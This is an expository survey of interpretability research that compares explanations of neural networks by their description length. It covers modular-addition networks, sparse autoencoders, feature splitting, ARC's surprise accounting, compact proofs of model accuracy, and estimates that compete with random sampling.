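A catalogue gets longer with every case it covers, while an algorithm hardly grows, so one way to tell them apart is to count the bits needed to state the explanation. A short explanation that gets most cases wrong is useless, so the count also has to include the bits needed to correct its errors.

The minimum description length principle, a standard method for choosing between statistical models, adds up the two costs in what statisticians call a two-part code:

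total length = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given the explanation)

L(explanation) is the length in bits of the explanation, and L(behaviour given the explanation) is the length in bits of a list of everything the explanation gets wrong or leaves open. The best explanation by this measure is the one with the smallest total.

### The bill for addition modulo 59

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, which has 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs. Each answer is one of 59 numbers and takes log₂ 59 ≈ 5.88 bits. If the answers come in a fixed order, the table doesn't have to list the pairs, so the full table takes about 20,500 bits. Since a + b = b + a, 1,770 entries are enough, which shortens the table to about 10,400 bits.

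The one-line Python program `lambda a,b:(a+b)%59` gives the same answers in 19 characters, or 152 bits at 8 bits per character. Only the 59 depends on the size of the task, and the number of characters needed to write a number p grows with log p.

| p | Full table (bits) | Table using a + b = b + a (bits) | Program (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 35 | 144 |
| 59 | 20,500 | 10,400 | 152 |
| 113 | 87,100 | 43,900 | 160 |
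| 1,009 | 10.2 million | 5.1 million | 168 |

The full table is shorter than the program for every p up to 7, which seems right because a rule saves little when there are only a few dozen cases.

The second part of the code matters when the rule has exceptions. To correct one answer, we have to specify which of the 3,481 pairs the rule gets wrong (11.8 bits) and what the network answers instead (5.9 bits). Ten exceptions therefore add about 176 bits, which still leaves the rule much shorter than the table. But suppose a network has memorized 30% of the pairs and gets the rest wrong. The rule would then need some 2,400 corrections, or about 43,000 bits, and a plain table of the network's answers would be shorter. So the criterion favours a catalogue when the network itself behaves like one.

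### The same function inside different networks

The 152-bit program fits a Clock network and a Pizza network equally well, because it describes only the function both compute. To explain a particular network, we have to include its internal steps in the behaviour we explain.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did this for a step that earlier work on Pizza networks had left unexplained. The network's MLP layer receives the midpoint between a and b, which lies at half the angle of their sum, and doubles that angle. Zhong and colleagues found this by running the layer on every possible input. Yip and colleagues call such a list of cases a "null interpretation", because it's as long as the behaviour it should explain.

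They found that the layer approximates an integral. Write θ for the angle of the sum a + b and γ for the angle of a candidate answer c. Then

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own φ, which shifts its input by φ and its output by almost exactly 2φ, and it contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's weights set the rectangle's width.

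Describing each neuron's contribution this way requires its frequency, φ and width, or about 1,500 numbers for the layer's 512 neurons. Listing every neuron's activation on every pair would require about 1.8 million. The integral is only an approximation, so the description also needs some corrections, but it is still much shorter than the list. Yip and colleagues report that the account also held for another 150 networks.

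How much detail to count is partly a choice, and that choice affects the dispute over whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons together and concluded that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. In terms of the two-part code, the question is whether one shared description plus corrections is shorter than two separate descriptions.

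### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by its length

For language models, the activations are what researchers have mostly tried to describe briefly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a network's activations to a friend, up to an agreed error. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once, and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. With D features in the dictionary, L₀ of them active and B bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

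L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

because each active feature needs a strength and an index number.

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated this length for a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength, it needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, they consider a complete catalogue, a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits for it. (They print 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them.) The autoencoder has the lowest figure, but the comparison is tilted in its favor because it recovers only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

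These figures leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the sender transmits it only once, so on a large dataset the messages make up most of the total length. This is reasonable when the dictionary has a fixed size, but a catalogue's dictionary grows with the data. Suppose there are 100 million tokens and the catalogue has an entry for each one. An index number then takes 27 bits and a strength 7, so the message takes only 34 bits per token, compared with the autoencoder's 1,405. But the catalogue's dictionary now contains 100 million lists of 768 numbers, which adds 5,376 bits per token, while the autoencoder's dictionary adds about 1.3. Comparing description lengths without the dictionary can therefore favor the catalogue.

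Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of various widths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those that had the same error on test images. They rounded the feature strengths to roughly 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and calculated the average number of bits needed to encode each feature from how often it took each value. The features of the widest and sparsest autoencoders looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those of the narrowest were small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features were pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

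This is the result one would hope for, and the method wasn't designed to find strokes. But these autoencoders described images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment can't show that the shortest description matches a network's own parts.

A short description can still be unreadable. A compressed computer file, for example, is short, but nobody can understand it piece by piece. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up their meanings to understand the whole.

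### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, it often has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Some splits reflect a real distinction, but others produce, for example, dozens of features for the letter P, each for a different context. If splitting continues far enough, the dictionary ends up with one feature per input.

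Ayonrinde and colleagues use an example to show why sparsity encourages feature splitting. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each and use both when they occur together. Or it can have three features that never overlap, for A alone, B alone, and the combination. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction, but the second uses one feature instead of two for the combination, so its sparsity penalty is always lower.

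Splitting off the combination of A and B as its own entry shortens the description only if the combination is common enough. If A and B are independent, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and the split raises the average description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If they coincide in 8% of inputs, the split lowers it to 0.685 bits.

Description length doesn't rule out Olah's datapoint features, because giving a frequently repeated input its own feature shortens the description of the activations.

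Continuous quantities are especially prone to splitting. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoder divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the training loss kept falling slightly. On a real network, features used for these arcs are not available for rarer concepts. In one simulation, where the data contained one common curve and a very large number of rarer items, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct items.

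Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders reach this state. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped subdividing early, and real activations may well be more like those points.

Two problems related to *feature splitting* need different remedies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes splitting from absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover, and from hedging, where a dictionary that is too small merges several correlated features into one. Because of hedging, a shorter dictionary can be worse. The review found no study establishing that the split features reported in GPT-2 small have distinct causal roles. Without such a test, it's hard to tell which splits reflect the model and which are artifacts of the dictionary.

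### Describing a curve in pieces

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a continuous quantity of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tracks how many characters the current line already has so that it can predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width. Ten features represent this count. For instance, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

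Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a single twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in just six dimensions. The ten features look like a short catalogue of ranges, but they are more like markers along this curve. How strongly two neighbouring features fire indicates the model's position between them.

The feature description and the curve description are both accurate, and Gurnee and colleagues use both. Their difference in length matters once the model computes with the count. The model has to compare the count with the line width, which lies on its own curve, to find out how much room is left. If each quantity has ten features, the feature description may need up to 100 interactions between pairs. In the curve description, an attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset, and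 several heads with different offsets cover the range. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of describing many small pieces a "complexity tax".

The geometric description isn't always available, however. Finding it took researchers a lot of time even for a quantity as simple as a character count, and for many concepts nobody knows what the curve should measure. A straight line would have been an even shorter description, and it predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but it would have been wrong because the model doesn't store the count along a straight line.

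Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tried to automate this sort of saving. Their method groups directions into blocks, so one block can represent a whole curve or surface. They count the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the position within each block, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Most of the saving comes from specifying which parts are active. Choosing 30 single directions out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits, while choosing 10 blocks of three out of 1,000 takes about 78.

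Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions on DINOv3, a large vision model, at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. The best blocks had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, a single block covered curves at all the angles for which earlier researchers had found separate neurons and autoencoder features. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many autoencoder features were an artefact of the method. This is good evidence that an explanation can turn out as a catalogue because of its vocabulary, even when the network has something simpler inside.

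### Compressive refinement

Gauderis and colleagues propose a general theory of such reductions. They divide the complexity of an explanation into representation complexity, which covers the parts and the wiring between them, and interpretation complexity, which covers relating those parts to concepts a person understands. A compressive refinement rewrites the network as a different arrangement of parts that computes the same thing with lower representation complexity. Replacing one opaque layer with several simple components is an example, as long as the extra wiring adds less complexity than the simpler components remove.

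Because we know a network's weights exactly, we can decide in advance how much error is acceptable and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimizing the total of complexity and error. The limit applies to each component as well as to the final output. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a valid and very short description of any component.

A shorter arrangement may have stranger parts, so Gauderis and colleagues add a parsimony criterion. A refinement improves the explanation if and only if

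decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

If the new arrangement saves 1,000 bits but its parts take 1,200 more bits to interpret, the total is 200 bits longer, so the old arrangement was better. Interpretation complexity is hard to measure because it depends on what the reader already knows.

Gauderis and colleagues give shorter codes to the kinds of structure that people tend to find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks arrangements in the same order as human readers would, every compression is an improvement. But the theory can't establish whether the ranking is right. They leave practical tools for future work.

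### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, counts in a related way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total surprise of a phenomenon as the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of independent facts about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold.

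ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs and feed into one last gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and we want to know why.

| What we have noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
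| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each TRUE output takes one bit to encode. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, which reduces the bits needed to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 per input. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and on its own saves barely more than that. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, though, it implies that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the OR is always TRUE and the outputs take no bits to encode.

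An ordinary two-part code could describe all 256 outputs as "always TRUE", which takes far fewer than 23 bits and doesn't mention the circuit. Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit fixed and measures how well we understand why it behaves as it does, which is closer to the goal of mechanistic interpretability.

ARC also applies it to memorization. If a network has memorized a set of facts, an explanation that uses any general patterns the network has learned may have a lower total surprise than a lookup table. If no such explanation exists, ARC considers the table good enough.

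The number of bits in the example depends on what we expected of the circuit beforehand. Noticing the OR adds one bit to the explanation only if we expected each gate to be an AND or an OR with equal probability. With more types of gate to choose from, it would add more. This hardly matters for a small circuit, but it is not obvious what we should have expected of a language model's weights.

### Which language, and a description of what?

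Every bit count depends in some way on the language used to write the explanation. The program for addition is short because Python already has symbols for addition and remainders. We could just as well invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the entire table.

By a standard theorem, switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one to the other. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, the program is still shorter than the table for p = 59, at 2,152 bits against 20,500. For p = 11, the table takes only 419 bits, so adding the translator makes the program longer than the table. Comparisons are therefore safest when the gap is large and keeps growing as we add inputs.

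The theorem is less useful for autoencoders because a dictionary of features isn't a general-purpose language. It can do little more than add directions together, so it has to describe a circle in pieces. If an explanation is long, it's worth trying another vocabulary before concluding that the network has no simpler structure.

The length of an explanation also depends on what it describes. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that sparse dictionaries give short descriptions of a network's activations, while they use their own method to look for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that lead from input to output. They regard the length of the weight description as only a proxy for this, and say that nobody yet has a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation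 is. Shortening the description of the activations can also make the description of the computation wrong, as happens with a datapoint feature.

### The short program that writes a huge table

Description length works least well as a measure for enormous tables that a tiny program can generate. For example, a short program can produce a table of the best move in every possible chess position by playing out every possible game to the end and, where several moves are equally good, taking the first in alphabetical order. The table therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, but reading that program would teach people little about chess strategy.

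A program containing a small network's training code, its random seed and the rule that generates its training data may fit on a few pages. On a suitable machine, this program reproduces every weight exactly, so it needs no corrections. By the two-part code, it could be an excellent explanation of an addition network, even though it doesn't describe any circles or angles the network uses to add.

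Jason Gross, a researcher in interpretability and software verification, replies that we have been measuring the wrong length (interview with Filan, 2025, episode 40 of the podcast AXRP). Gross starts from a record of every operation the network performs on every input, which represents no understanding. An explanation is good to the extent that it shortens this whole record, and Gross measures the shortening by the length of a proof about the network's behaviour.

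By this measure, the training program no longer has an advantage, because after running it we would still have to run the finished network on every input, which makes the record longer. The chess program does even worse, because the record of every possible game is far longer than the table.

Even the one-line program for addition doesn't shorten the check by itself. If we run it on every pair and compare each result with the network's, we still have 3,481 cases to go through. To shorten the check, we need reasoning that covers many inputs at once. The angle-addition formula is true of all angles, so a single proof covers every pair. Similarly, Yip and colleagues used their integral to limit how far the MLP layer's output could be from the formula, working from the weights alone, without running the layer on all the pairs.

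## Turning an explanation into a proof and measuring the proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right. Gross and colleagues tried to prove as much of this accuracy as they could with as little computation as possible.

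Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem, which people prove once by hand, covers every network of this design. It states that a certain program, given the network's weights, never returns a number above the network's accuracy. The calculation is a run of that program on one particular network, and its result b is a lower bound:

accuracy ≥ b

The calculation is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy, so a score of 1 means that b equals the true accuracy.

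The program could run the network on every input. The bound would then be exact, but the proof would need a separate step for each case, which puts it at the catalogue end of the scale. At the other end, a program that always returns 0 gives a valid bound for every network but no information about any of them. An explanation is useful to the extent that it allows a high bound with far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

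Such a proof tests whether we understand why the network is accurate. Without a proof, a few thousand random inputs would still give a good estimate of how accurate it is.

### How the networks find the largest number

These transformers have one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. The head divides its attention among the four numbers and adds up their contributions in those proportions. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

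Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 20, 40, 41, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. For 40, 40, 40, 41, it gives only 53% to 41, so inputs with several numbers just below the largest are the hardest.

The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path by which the last number influences the output without passing through the head hardly matters either.

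### Assuming the worst about what is unexplained

A proof can't establish that a part is unimportant just by setting it to zero, though this is a common check. A lower bound has to hold for whatever the part actually does on each of the 16.8 million inputs. If the program doesn't calculate a part's effect on some input, it has to use the most harmful effect that the weights allow, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Everything the explanation leaves out lowers the bound, and a false explanation can't raise it.

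The cubic proof needs only a small part of the explanation. Whether a wrong answer beats the right one depends on a sum with one term for each number in the input. If the input contains several different smaller numbers, replacing them all with the most harmful one can only make the sum worse. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here, instead of the fourth power or more.

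The sub-cubic proofs consider two numbers at a time instead of going through all these triples. They rely on more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends very little on the last number. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so the program can treat them as one group and assume the worst effect any of them could have.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
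|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified table of attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper check of the simplification | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses another 25 points.

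The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Let f be 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Let g average 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, with z moving it at most 0.1 from that average. The true minimum is about 10. If we minimize f and g separately, we get −0.1, because f is smallest at y = 2 and g is smallest at y = 1. If we first move g's average for each y into f, then f becomes 10 for both values of y. The rest of g is at least −0.1, so the bound is 9.9.

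This works only if z has little effect on g, and we have to study the network to know where that is true. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the proved accuracy from 35% to 70% while keeping the proof about the same length.

### Counting what the explanation leaves open

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, as Gross and colleagues call it. This is the number of values we still have to look up in the network after assuming the structure that the explanation describes. Running every input assumes no structure, so we have to look up 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs. The full catalogue therefore contains 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values, or about a billion.

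Splitting the network into its separate paths replaces this catalogue with five much smaller tables, such as one that lists the attention score for every pair of numbers. Together they have 12,800 entries, roughly consistent with the 2¹⁴ (16,384) reported for the cubic proof.

The lowest figure in the table, 2¹², is still about half the network's 8,320 weights. A 64 × 64 table, which has 2¹² entries, describes how the head copies numbers. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with little computation, partly because they did not understand how the weights carry out the copying. The measure therefore shows that their explanation gives a rule for attention but still relies on a catalogue for copying.

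Across all 102 of their proof strategies, proofs that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds, because they also tend to be shorter and throw away more detail. A fair comparison has to hold proof length fixed.

Gross and colleagues made one from the attention scores. Since attention hardly depends on the last number, a single column of 64 scores can nearly replace the 64 × 64 table, though how closely it does so varies between networks. On average, the part of the table that the column captures is about 620 times as large as the next-largest part. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound was tighter for networks where this ratio was higher.

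This supports the idea that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds, but the evidence is modest. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, and for between 22% and 42% with other input lengths or ranges of numbers. The ratio measures the faithfulness of only one part of the explanation.

### From four numbers to twenty

Gross and colleagues reused the proofs on networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, running the network on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took 2²⁹ operations and less than two minutes, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

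Going from four numbers to 20 therefore multiplied the length of the catalogue by 2¹⁰¹ and that of the cubic proof by 16. This is the difference in growth one expects between a catalogue and an algorithm. The proofs also cover all inputs, although the four-number networks were trained on less than 2.5% of theirs.

The guarantees cover only accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, though the method extends to other measures and distributions. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave this gap for later work. They also acknowledge that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insight into these networks.

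### A bound on an MLP layer

Attention-only transformers have no MLP layers, which are usually the hardest part to explain briefly. Yip and colleagues applied the method to an MLP layer in their Pizza networks for addition modulo 59. They used their finding that the layer approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one at each neuron's angle φ.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and easy to handle separately. For the |x|/2 part, they showed that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2 in magnitude.

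Each rectangle has the correct height at its neuron's φ. At a distance d from φ, the curve differs from that height by at most 2d. A rectangle of width w centred on φ therefore has a total error of at most w²/2, or 0.005 for a width of 0.1. Yip and colleagues add up these limits for all neurons, using a formula that also covers off-centre rectangles. They then add an allowance for output shifts that aren't exactly twice the input shifts.

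None of these steps depends on a, b or the candidate answer, so one pass through the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs. The pass takes time proportional to the number of parameters.

| Frequency k | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 or more would be worthless, because an error that large could cancel the output completely. The proved limits are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors because the proof adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign. But a rectangle that is too high on one side of φ is often too low on the other, and overlaps between rectangles partly make up for gaps elsewhere. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate these cancellations with little computation.

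The account also fits some networks better than others. Of the 151 networks trained, 100 had the same main frequency going into and coming out of every neuron. Across those 100 networks, the actual errors were all below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies. For these frequencies, the median upper limit on the error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a naive calculation.

These limits apply to the layer's error, not the network's accuracy. They also leave out a smaller effect that turned out to matter. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied uses the Pizza method, but the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 98%. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. That response adds a term to the scores that favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite each other, which is where the Pizza method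 is weak. So an explanation can pass a test on the part it describes and still miss something the network relies on.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Proofs are most useful for choosing between two explanations of the same network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) is about such a dispute. Its networks learn to take two rearrangements of five objects, such as cards, and name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

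In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that such a network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every candidate. They did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that neurons work by elimination. A neuron might stay inactive if the combined shuffle sends card 2 to position 4, and otherwise raise the scores of all the shuffles that don't send it there. This is called the coset account, because the shuffles that send card 2 to position 4 form what mathematicians call a coset.

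Wu and colleagues found the patterns behind both accounts in every network they examined, along with a structure that links them. The weights contain a small set of vectors that every shuffle only rearranges. In their main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each card, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. When the weights follow this pattern exactly, the right answer leads the wrong ones by the same amount for every input, so a single run of the network is enough to check all 14,400 pairs.

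Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof has to allow for the difference:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the ideal network.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the lead is larger than this distance.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the other 55, the proved accuracy was 0%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. The proof based on the coset account gave 0% for every network, because the possible distance between the real and ideal scores was larger than the lead.

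The new account did not fit 45 of the 100 networks. In some, a direction that should have been the same for all neurons varied. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the remaining 55 networks, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%. If Wu and colleagues had looked only for the patterns in individual neurons, they would probably have claimed to understand all 100 networks.

But a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation. The coset account describes a real pattern, and there is no fixed procedure for translating an informal explanation into a program, so someone might find a less wasteful way to turn it into a proof. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a useless bound as weak evidence against it.

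Their account also has support apart from the proofs. Networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set for the common kind has five vectors, so the network needs 25 neurons to learn it, while the rare kind needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also use this dispute as the opening example in *Evaluating Explanations*, where they ask what makes one explanation better than another. They draw a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These include accuracy on known data, success on new data, simplicity, and being hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They apply the list to clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs. They find that compact proofs do well because the method takes many of the virtues into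 account, including simplicity, which they think the rest of the field neglects.

The verdict is reasonable, since a proof's length and its bound together measure simplicity and accuracy. But it is not independent, because Jaburi co-wrote the group-operation study and Gross co-wrote all three studies that tried the method.

### How small errors add up

The main objection to compact proofs is that they may fail on large networks even when the explanation is good. An explanation leaves out many small, noise-like irregularities in the weights. In practice their effects mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't.

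Suppose a calculation has 100 errors, each either +1 or −1 at random. Their sum is typically about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. If using the worst case overstates the error tenfold at each of four successive steps, and the factors multiply, the final limit is 10,000 times too large.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with one layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and its simplified version is very accurate. To avoid the time needed to multiply the matrices, they simplified each one separately and assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy useless. A more careful way of bounding the error without the full multiplication recovered part of the accuracy bound, but that bound still fell from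 67.5% to 31.6% (last two rows of the Max-of-4 table).

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, a proof would have to check the noise case by case, and would be long even for a network that runs a simple algorithm.

Gross and colleagues reply that the difficulty of finding short proofs reflects real gaps in our understanding. This reply fits the networks where Wu and colleagues found departures from their account. It is less convincing for noise, because if the leftovers have no structure, there is nothing more to understand about them, yet the proof is still penalized.

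### Estimates in place of guarantees

One option is to give up the guarantee and seek a good estimate instead. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, along lines that the Alignment Research Center has developed. In the example with 100 errors, we would assume the errors are independent unless the explanation gives a reason to think otherwise, and estimate their combined size as 10.

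Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are correlated for a reason nobody has noticed. ARC conjectures that any large discrepancy must have a structural cause, which we can then add to the explanation. But nothing in the estimate shows when such a cause is missing.

Without a guarantee, we also need a new standard for how good an estimate should be. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes comparing it with random sampling at equal cost. To estimate a network's average output, we can run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by N. An estimate based on an explanation should do at least as well in the time that N runs would take:

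(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is no longer than roughly the network's number of weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The estimate has to follow from the network's structure. ARC doesn't define this requirement formally but gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. An estimate of the kind ARC wants would be 100/2ⁿ, because without an explanation we can't infer anything about the other inputs from these 100, so a catalogue changes the estimate only by the amount its listed cases contribute to the average.

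In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the average. To close this loophole, ARC divides each input into a context and a remainder. The explanation is fixed before a context is chosen at random, and we then have to use it to estimate the average output for that context. A list with an answer for every context would also work, but it would exceed the length limit once there were many more contexts than weights.

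In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks have parts that are effectively random. If the average depends on 1,024 unrelated values and we have time to look at only 512, no explanation can help much. When a network has structure, an explanation can do much better than sampling. For example, if an output requires three independent events that each have a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each event separately with about three million runs in total.

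Unlike the others, this standard can be met by an explanation that a person can't understand. ARC expects explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, and expects only an algorithm to use them. Beating sampling is therefore at most part of what someone needs from an explanation they want to read and judge.

### How far the sampling test has come

The strongest result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer changes it. For instance, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate directly that the average output is 1/√(2π)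 ≈ 0.399.

The values in later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe averages, correlations between pairs of neurons, and relations among three or more neurons. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate if the layers are wide enough.

With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same compute for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once they tracked fourth-order relations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth and a small enough error, sampling needs more operations than their method by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect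 it to extend to others such as ReLU.

The advantage is especially clear for rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, they estimated how often an internal value exceeded a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million, which that many random runs would almost always miss.

However, a network with random weights has not learned anything, so it has no algorithm to explain and the explanation can be empty. The result shows that reasoning from weights can beat sampling, but it doesn't yet test whether an explanation of a trained network has found its algorithm. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because their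 estimates have good guarantees only for random networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also reported substantial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of its researchers, describes the wider problem as open. One obstacle is that a network's weights might hide its algorithm. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide an algorithm in the same way, studying the finished network might not be enough. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, while the structure is forming.

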